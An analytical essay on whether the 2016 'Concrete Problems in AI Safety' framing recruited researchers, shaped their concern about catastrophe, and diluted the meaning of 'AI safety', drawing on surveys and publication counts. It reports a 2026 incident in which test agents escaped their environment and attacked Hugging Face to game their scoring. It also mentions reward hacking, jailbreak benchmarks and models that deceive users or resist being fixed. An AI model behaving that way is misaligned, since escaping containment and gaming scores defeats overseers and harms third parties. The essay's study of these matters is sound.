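Catherine Olsson was much less committed when she arrived. She was unhappy in a doctoral programme in computational neuroscience, which she found solitary and slow. She asked Greg Brockman of OpenAI, a slight acquaintance from MIT, whether he had any jobs. Deep learning was on the rise, and she wanted to join in for "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". Many of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she also wanted to work somewhere people were discussing them.

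Olsson, unlike Ziegler, could have been brought in by the framing, because she became seriously concerned herself only after she joined. But the reasons she gave for joining were pay, prestige, curiosity and worried friends. She was drawn partly by talk of the long term, which the engineering framing played down.

Amodei's route into AI safety, through speech recognisers that failed on unfamiliar accents, resembles the one that "Concrete Problems" offered other researchers. But even he had known Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's more alarming arguments for some time before he helped to write the paper.

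The interview with Olsson and Ziegler shows that by 2018 concrete problems were also attracting programmers who were already worried about AI and were now taking up machine learning. The hope in 2016 had been that machine learning researchers would take up safety. Olsson told listeners who had come through effective altruism, perhaps after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that the book's examples were far removed from the systems engineers were building, and she urged them to take any small step towards machine learning. She thought that some safety problems were ready for ordinary software engineers, while others still needed researchers to work out the right questions. Ziegler's team of about six people had just advertised for a software engineer, with no machine learning experience required, and Wiblin told listeners that a grants programme might cover their living costs while they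 retrained.

### From 100 entrants to counterfactual recruits

One way to estimate how many researchers the framing brought in is to count everyone who entered the field and subtract those who would have come anyway. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people began technical safety work between 2016 and 2020. If 45 were already worried about catastrophe, 25 came for a good job, and 15 came because later progress in AI alarmed them, the framing might have recruited the remaining 15.

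The subtraction is too crude, however. Some of the 45 worried people might have given up if they had never found a problem they could work on, and some of the last 15 might have come anyway through a friend. A better method estimates, for each group $g$ of $n_g$ entrants, the share $f_g$ who would have stayed away without the framing. The number of counterfactual recruits is then

$$R = \sum_g n_g f_g.$$

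The same 100 entrants give very different answers under different guesses about $f_g$:

| Main reason for entering | Entrants | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Already worried | 45 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Salary or career | 25 | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| Later progress in AI | 15 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| None of these | 15 | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **Counterfactual recruits** | | **about 6** | **about 19** | **about 39** |

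These numbers are illustrative. With the middle guesses, about half the recruits who would not have come otherwise are from groups that the simple subtraction excluded. Even an exact count of the entrants who were already worried would leave most of the uncertainty, because nobody knows how many of them needed a concrete problem before they could start.

The calculation also leaves out anyone whom the framing put off. A student might have gone into another field because cleaning robots seemed trivial, but would have joined safety research if somebody had told her about the risk of extinction. Students like her would not appear in any survey of people who work on safety. Ten such people would lower the middle estimate from about 19 to about 9 and turn the low estimate into a net loss of about 4.

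The answer also depends on what the framing is compared with. If nobody had published a list of practical safety problems in 2016, researchers would have had less to work on. They would have had just as much to work on if the same six people had published the same five problems with a frank introduction about superintelligence, so only that comparison would show what the milder framing achieved. Far fewer researchers might have needed the milder framing than needed the list.

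### Records that could replace the guesses

Better estimates of $f_g$ would need a sample of people who published technical safety research in those years, including academics who never joined a safety organisation. An interviewer could ask when they first worried about AI, what they read before changing direction and what else they had nearly done, then check the answers against their earlier papers. Ziegler's offer from MIRI is better evidence of what he would otherwise have done than his own guess would be. Old job applications would also help because applicants wrote them before they knew how their careers would turn out, though they may have flattered their prospective employers.

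Open Philanthropy thought that about eight of the 37 winning projects in the 2015 grant round had been below the bar for funding when it decided to contribute. Someone with the reviewers' scores could compare the researchers on those projects with the applicants who narrowly missed a grant, and count how many in each group were still working on safety five years later. If the rejected applicants had stayed just as often, the grants probably recruited few people. But with only eight projects on one side, the comparison could detect only a very large difference. It would also test the effect of the money, not the framing, since everyone who applied had read the same invitation.

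## Did the recruits come to share the concern about catastrophe?

Suppose Ben, the image researcher, accepts Anna's money and spends three years studying cars that miss pedestrians in fog. He may come to share her fear that the same kind of failure in a far more capable machine could kill everyone. He may build an excellent fog detector without ever forming a view about extinction. Or he may consider her arguments and conclude that they are wrong.

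How much this matters to Anna depends on whether Ben has to share her worry to do useful work. If weak and strong systems fail in similar ways, as Amodei thought, Ben's methods will be useful whatever he believes. But Christiano advised people to be fussy and look for problems that companies can make money without solving. Ben is unlikely to do this unless he is worried himself. And if he rejects the fear, he may discourage his students from working on catastrophic risk, with the authority of someone who has done safety research.

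### What surveys of authors have found

Katja Grace of the AI Impacts project has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team writes to everyone it can reach who published in certain leading conferences and journals, offers payment, and keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't mention risk. The questions hardly change between surveys, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of those asked in October 2023 were identical to earlier ones.

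A separate team ran a similar survey in the autumn of 2019, and 524 researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML answered it (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

The latest AI Impacts survey results came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. The survey team emailed 19,874 authors, and about a tenth replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team had 1,580 responses.

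| Answers from | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome | Gave at least a 10% chance | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | 47% |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | 68% |
| 2022 | 5% or more | 48% | – |
| 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 38% to 51%, depending on the question | about 70% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 51% | 72% |

The questions behind the middle columns were worded differently. Some were about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction, while others were about extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power.

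Support for safety research rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2019 and then levelled off. The median estimated probability of disaster was the same in 2016 and 2023, and rose only afterwards. Taken at face value, safety research gained many supporters in the three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" while the typical researcher became no more afraid. The engineering framing might well have had that effect, since it promotes the research without appealing to fear. But Zhang and colleagues described safety more broadly in their question, which may account for much of the rise.

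The doubling of the median after 2023 is also less dramatic than it looks. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when the share answering 10 percent or more goes from slightly under half to slightly over half. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 percent for one version of the question in 2023, a figure that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats, to 18.3 percent in 2024.

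Saying that society should do more safety research also doesn't commit anyone to much. In the 2024 survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted more of it, but opinions about the pace of AI development split almost evenly, with 34 percent preferring it to be faster, 34 percent preferring it to be slower, and 29 percent liking the current pace.

### How worried is a worried researcher?

Researchers look far less worried about catastrophe when asked to name their biggest worry about AI in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from the summer of 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent of them named existential risk, and 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up two or three times as often.

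O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, which they think treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that its survey is better run, and contrasts its 15 percent response rate in 2023 with 4 percent for the O'Donovan survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Both numbers are right, because 7.6 percent of the people they invited started the survey and about 4 percent were included in the analysis.

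The two sets of answers are compatible because, as Portfolio points out, a researcher can think there is a one in ten chance of disaster and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. Whether Ben "shares the concern" therefore depends heavily on the definition. About half of researchers share it if that means giving extinction or something similar at least a 10 percent chance, and about one in thirty do if it has to be their main worry. Anna presumably needs something in between, a worry strong enough to affect which problems Ben chooses, and neither survey measured that.

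The word "catastrophic" is no more reliable as a guide. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of such an outcome. Someone could therefore expect a catastrophic cyberattack without accepting Bostrom's arguments.

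Some sceptics also refuse to take part in the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined after reading the 2023 questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

Refusals like his probably don't distort the results much. A very small informal poll by Grace suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents don't reply because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. A tenth would be 8.5 percent of the researchers invited in 2023. If all of them put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, the median for everyone invited would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace also found that researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human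 machines gave the same median as the full sample, 5 percent.

### Why these surveys cannot follow Ben

Each AI Impacts survey covers researchers who had published recently. Comparing two surveys shows how the group's views changed overall, but not whether any individual researcher's views changed.

The share of researchers who are concerned about catastrophe can rise without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 authors, 200 give disaster at least a 10 percent chance. Eight years later, all 1,000 are still publishing and hold the same views, but 4,000 newcomers have joined, of whom 2,200 give it at least 10 percent. The share has risen from 20 to 48 percent. The field of AI did grow quickly in these years, and AI Impacts widened its survey pool in 2023 from two publication venues to six.

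The people who came to safety through the engineering framing are also too few to noticeably change the overall results. If they made up two in every hundred authors, and all of them became worried about catastrophe, the share of worried authors would rise by at most two percentage points. None of the published results separates these authors from the rest.

Following the same people can give a quite different picture. Zhang's team also contacted researchers who had taken part in the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outdo people at every task, moved from 2062 to 2076 between 2016 and 2019. The forecast from the successive groups surveyed by AI Impacts hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, going from 2061 to 2059. These forecasts concern dates rather than danger, the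 two periods differ in length, and the people who agreed to answer twice may have been unusual, but the comparison suggests that cross-sectional surveys can miss changes in the same people's views.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the same people before and after they heard the arguments at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was already around 50 percent. People who attend an event about extinction are mostly worried about it already. To learn what happens to someone like Ben, a survey would have to start with people who came to work on an ordinary engineering problem such as fog.

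### Missing concepts

Field's 2025 survey of 111 people comes closest to showing what a recruit might not have learned. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Respondents rated how familiar they were with several ideas, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as resources.

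Only 21 percent said they knew that idea well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent "had heard of" it, which understates what the respondents knew.) The correlation between knowing the idea and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in people's answers.

The link Field found between familiarity and concern may mostly reflect who was in the sample. Safety researchers know the vocabulary of their field, and on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Suppose that safety researchers rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else, that ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3, and that familiarity made no difference to views within either group.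 Combining the two groups would still produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and agreement that the risks are overstated. So a handful of safety researchers could have produced nearly all of the link.

Putting scalable oversight in engineering terms had not made it familiar to most of the researchers Field surveyed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included it among its five problems in 2016, yet 58 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, almost as many as the 63 percent for instrumental convergence.

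Fifteen percent of those who knew about scalable oversight thought that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI system, compared with 41 percent of the others. The safety researchers in the sample probably account for part of this gap. Still, we would expect such a gap if practical problems sometimes lead people to worry about catastrophe. Someone who has tried to supervise a system too fast or too complicated to check has a reason to doubt that people can always switch it off.

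The other four problems don't all lead there. A detector that misses pedestrians in fog can kill someone, but it doesn't stop Ben from fixing it. After several successful fixes, he may reasonably conclude that AI systems fail, engineers notice, and the next version is better. Instrumental convergence is the argument that this process stops working at some point, because a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent the fix. A researcher can master all five problems without coming across that argument. If nobody tells Ben about it, the framing may leave him with good evidence for optimism, and he would reject Anna's fear without having heard the main reason for it.

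People can reach the conclusion without knowing the term, however. Fifty-one percent of Field's respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most didn't know the standard argument. Forty-three percent thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These respondents may think that Yudkowsky exaggerates but that somebody should work on the problem anyway, which would make them good candidates to do useful work without sharing the alarm.

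### What individual researchers say

Dietterich is a plausible example of that outcome. He signed the Puerto Rico letter, won one of the research grants that followed, and years later still disliked questions that start from extinction. But we don't know how he would have answered the survey he declined. He was also an eminent researcher before anyone tried to recruit him, so he may never have needed the framing to support safety research.

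Catherine Olsson is the best example of someone who came to share the concern. She became seriously worried only after she joined OpenAI, but her friends and many of her new colleagues were already worried. Her story suggests that the people around a researcher may matter more than the problem the researcher starts with. Ben, working on fog in an ordinary university department, would have no such people around him.

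A frightening statement from a safety researcher may be weak evidence about recruitment, because the researcher may already have been worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". But by 2019 he already put the chance of losing most of the value of the future in the tens of percent. He seems to have changed his view of how soon the danger will come.

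Other researchers at AI companies have become just as open. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the first twelve. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk.

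These interviews can't show how common such views are. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. An estimate given in 2026 also doesn't show whether the person was already frightened when they entered the field.

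Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned in September 2026, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well. If he is right, building powerful systems does not by itself make people afraid of them, and what their colleagues believe seems to make a difference. Coxon also said that executives express fear in private but choose sensible phrases for the press. That is one angry former employee's impression, but it suggests that people were still reluctant to voice these fears publicly after the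 embarrassment of 2016 had faded.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most famous researchers to warn about extinction, helped create the methods that others were trying to make safe, and neither entered the field through safety.

Bengio attributes his concern to advances in AI capability. In a TED talk quoted by International Business Times, he said that he and others had expected AI to take decades or even centuries, and that it might now be only a few years away. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and he too pointed to capability: "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us." In these remarks, neither man cites a result from safety research as the cause of his alarm.

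Two of the field's most respected members cite the speed of progress as a reason for their concern, which counts against the idea that researchers must come to worry about catastrophe gradually, by way of smaller failures. The framing of safety research did not control that speed. But to fear faster progress, a person must also believe that a very capable machine might not do what people want, and a researcher who had watched reward hacking for years might find that easier to accept. Safety research could therefore have contributed to someone's change of mind even if the person remembers only being amazed by a new model.

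### ChatGPT, Hugging Face and the rest of the news

Events between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could explain differences in their results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges that the 2023 survey came after the release of ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4, and after two open letters about the dangers of AI. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the median chance of disaster stayed at about 5 percent on most versions of the question. Researchers evidently took those events as a sign that powerful AI was closer, but the typical researcher did not come to think disaster was more likely.

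The events of July 2026 were more directly about danger. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when they escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to smartmania.cz's account of their findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could outwit it.

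That closely resembles reward hacking. The agents pursued the score instead of its purpose, as the boat did in Amodei's example, but they broke into another company, whereas the boat's behavior was confined to its game. Amodei and his co-authors predicted in 2016 that such problems would matter more as systems became more capable. The incident is therefore good evidence that they chose at least one problem well, and that someone could learn about a serious danger from a toy example.

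The attack is not evidence that the engineering framing changed anyone's mind. Even people who know about reward hacking can disagree about what the attack means. Anna would see systems that circumvented their makers to get a score, and would ask what happens when they get much better at it. Ben might see a badly sealed test environment that engineers should fix. He would have a point, since OpenAI's testing procedures had gaps. His training in practical failures might help him understand the attack sooner than most people, but also make him quicker to classify it as a bug.

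The incident is a strong rival explanation for any alarm that appeared afterwards. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and suggests that the summer of 2026 may be remembered as the time when their fears reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) likewise treats the attack as part of what such people had long feared. If Ben became frightened in August 2026, Anna should hesitate to attribute his fear to a project he had started three years earlier.

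After these events, the news site Cybernews ran a small survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Thirty percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Nearly four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development.

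That is well above the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, and sampling error alone can't explain the gap. But AI Impacts had asked which global pace of AI development would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked about frontier systems, and the two surveys recruited people differently. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the summer.

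A letter about slowing AI development was also in the news in July 2026, but as with the Puerto Rico letter, people could sign it for different reasons. Even when signatories do fear extinction, their signatures don't show whether a colleague, a chatbot or an example about a cleaning robot first persuaded them.

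## Did the meaning of "AI safety" become diluted?

If Ben publishes his fog detector, he can truthfully call it AI safety research, and so can someone who trains a chatbot to stop swearing. Anna uses the same phrase for preventing human extinction, so she may start to wonder what it still means.

A founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute argues in the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and stretched it to cover problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, so that their concern would look legitimate. The essay cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. The author thinks the effort partly succeeded but diluted the term. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher.

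Dilution is the widening of "AI safety" until work under that name no longer addresses catastrophic risk. The feared process runs roughly as follows and doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A broad label attracts researchers and money because almost anyone can work under it without embarrassment. The newcomers need publications, so they pick problems that come with a dataset and a score to beat. Their papers make up most of what there is to read, so students learn from them what the field is about and choose similar problems. Some of those students become reviewers and grant-makers. Eventually only a minority of the field is interested in how an AI system might resist being switched off, although its founders started it because they were worried about that problem.

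The label became hard for outsiders to interpret. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who was early in a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned otherwise, so a vague label need not mislead newcomers for long if their colleagues know the difference.

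### What happened to nanotechnology

The meaning of "nanotechnology" changed in a similar way. From the mid-1980s, Eric Drexler and a small group of advocates promoted molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology in which tiny mobile "assemblers" would build almost anything by bonding atoms together very precisely. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a law authorising the National Nanotechnology Initiative, an existing federal research programme. The programme largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which makes up most of what people now call nanotechnology.

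This history comes from Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, when "Concrete Problems" appeared. So the funder was studying such failures while it decided how to help the field grow.

But Muehlhauser's explanation doesn't fit the dilution story very well. He thinks Drexler's programme may have stalled simply because assemblers aren't feasible. He also suggests that its advocates courted a popular audience before doing much technical work and spoke dismissively of neighbouring sciences, and that chemists responded by keeping them out, though he stresses that he is very unsure whether any of this made a difference. If he is right, the engineering framing avoided these mistakes, because Amodei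 and his co-authors wrote a technical paper first and invited machine learning researchers to take part.

Machine learning researchers did not shut out the people who feared a catastrophe, either. Several of those people went on to found or lead well-funded laboratories. Nobody has built the assembler Drexler imagined, but AI systems have kept improving. A chemist can spend a career on nanoparticles without meeting anything that recalls Drexler's idea, whereas someone who tests language models may well find one that deceives its users and return to the older questions about catastrophe.

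Muehlhauser's longest case, bioethics, better supports the claim that newcomers learn a field from whatever texts are available. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so there was no market for textbooks. By 1984, 84 percent required one. Instructors used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, because it was available, and generations of doctors learned to reason in its terms rather than in the terms of their own professional association.

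### What researchers publish as AI safety

Bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications, can show what kinds of research are called AI safety. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015 and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning caused part of the growth in their set of papers. Words such as "robust", "adversarial" and "distribution" are prominent in those papers' titles and abstracts.

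The largest count of AI safety papers, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, with Serena Oduro, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva used a language model to apply a definition of safety to each title and abstract instead of searching for keywords, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images as well as giving a machine the right values. A paper counted as safety if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A further pass discarded papers that mentioned safety only as a side note.

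By this measure safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Over the six years the 2,182 safety papers divided as follows:

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
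| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents reason) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control, and biological risk | 3 | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 172 | 7.9% |

Twenty-eight papers, or 1.3 percent, are about scheming, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risk. Silva concludes that the catastrophic risks used to make the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed papers.

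That figure is easy to misread. Silva gave each paper one main topic, and researchers who fear a catastrophe work on several of the larger topics, including scalable oversight and interpretability, which Chris Olah wanted for auditing powerful systems. The count also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports, so the two papers on control in six years probably reflect where people publish such work more than how much of it they do.

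A bigger difficulty in using the study to measure dilution is its strict definition of safety. Silva deliberately put the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class, so Ben's fog detector would not count as safety. This excludes the diluted papers from the count. The study can therefore show what a narrowly defined field contains, but not how much people have broadened the term.

Of the safety papers, 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 percent of the AI ethics papers. This offers some support for the idea that most work labeled AI safety is easy to score. But machine learning research usually relies on automated metrics, and the engineering framing was supposed to make safety a normal part of machine learning.

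Silva complains that the label "AI safety" is too narrow. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and about one in nine mentioned any harm to people or social groups. Anna could complain from the same table that hardly anyone studies scheming.

### When a safety score measures capability

Nearly all these papers depend on automated scores, so it matters what the scores measure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks track anything besides how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting work as progress on safety when it mainly improves capability or reputation.

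They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

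Here is the calculation for five imaginary models, where 1 is the best rank:

| Model | Capability | Truthfulness test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If $d$ is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank, and $n$ is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

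Only D and E change places on the truthfulness test, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$. On the jailbreak test, which measures how well a model resists prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, $\sum d^2 = 20$ and $\rho = 0$. A company could move up the truthfulness ranking by training a bigger model, without working on truthfulness, but it could not expect a bigger model to move it up the jailbreak ranking.

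Ren and colleagues adjusted the real benchmarks so that a higher score always means a safer model. Some of their results were:

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
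| Discrim-Eval | Unbiased decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the top four benchmarks look like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and training compute. The bottom rows show that more capable models flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so nobody can rely on general progress to make AI safe.

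A high correlation doesn't prove that safety work contributed nothing, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would raise both scores. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also testing base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 0.70 in those models. The correlations in the middle of the table are less certain. With only 26 models, a measured 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.64, so the paper's cut-off of 0.4 for a "low" correlation doesn't reliably separate low correlations from higher ones.

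Sometimes a different formula makes a safety metric correlate much less with accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance. One common measure, the Brier score, combines calibration with a term that shrinks as forecasts become more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

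The meaning of "scalable oversight", one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems", drifted. According to Ren and colleagues, researchers increasingly used the term for giving models feedback on their reasoning and improving their mathematics. They also report that the topic had caught on among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, while the wider field had shown little interest. If so, people close to the original concern diluted the term, rather than newcomers. This may have happened because, as Ren and colleagues observe, others tend to accept whatever a well-known safety team publishes as safety research. Their other two explanations for safetywashing are companies' desire for good publicity and researchers' desire for grants.

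### Changes of name

People worried about advanced AI have renamed their field several times, usually to gain respectability or to distance themselves from other groups using the same name.

Yudkowsky's institute first aimed to create "friendly AI", and later to reduce the risk of unfriendly AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field before 2013 as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities through technology, and afterwards as separating from it and becoming more mainstream. The term "AI safety" suited the new period because it sounded like aviation safety. It also left out the ambition of "friendly AI" to build a powerful machine that would be good to people.

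"Alignment" was partly another attempt to get away from the term "friendly AI", and MIRI worked with Stuart Russell to introduce it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the sequel to the essay on safety, says the term originally meant making an AI system share a person's aims so fully that the person could safely delegate to it, so preventing car crashes didn't count. The language model GPT-3 could translate a list of fruit if someone started the list in the right way, but it didn't follow plain instructions. Making such models usable became an urgent practical problem, and researchers began to call the solution alignment too. The essay objects that getting a model to do what people want differs from getting it to *want* to do so, since a model can also fail through ignorance. A company that announces a well-aligned model may mean only that the model usually behaves as intended.

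"AI existential safety" was a direct response to dilution, and its supporters wanted to exclude everything short of existential risk. The phrase appears in the subtitle of a scholarly history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. "AI notkilleveryoneism" is a stranger term and excludes even more. A post that MIRI (2023) published begins by introducing a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older word in brackets as a translation. Companies are unlikely to use the term in advertisements, which is presumably part of its appeal. But it would also be a poor name for a university department, and it suggests that a badly aligned AI would kill literally everyone, which many people who take the risk seriously don't assume.

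The meanings of "alignment" and "AI safety" drift in both directions. The essayist recently heard a researcher say that he just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and thought the researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier. The essayist also finds that people are again using "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the phrase still covers more than that. If this is right, the dilution has partly reversed.

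Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Computer Weekly reported that the government had also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025).

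Officials disagreed about how much had changed. The government's press release, DSIT (2025), describes the change as a "reset", but the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in Fortune that the institute had focused on security from the start. Kyle also said that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Critics included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

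The new name is a mixed result for someone in Anna's position. It narrows the institute's subject by dropping bias, but the subject includes fraud, which is not a catastrophic risk. Kyle's examples are also all of people misusing AI, whereas Anna fears a system that does harm nobody intended.

### A large mixed field or a small pure one

Dilution lowers the share of a field's researchers who work on catastrophic risk, but their number can still grow. If a field of 40 people, all working on catastrophic risk, grows to 1,000 people, 100 of whom work on it, the share drops from 100 to 10 percent, but 60 more people are working on the problem. Anna might well prefer the larger field, particularly if the other 900 bring journals and university posts that her 100 can use.

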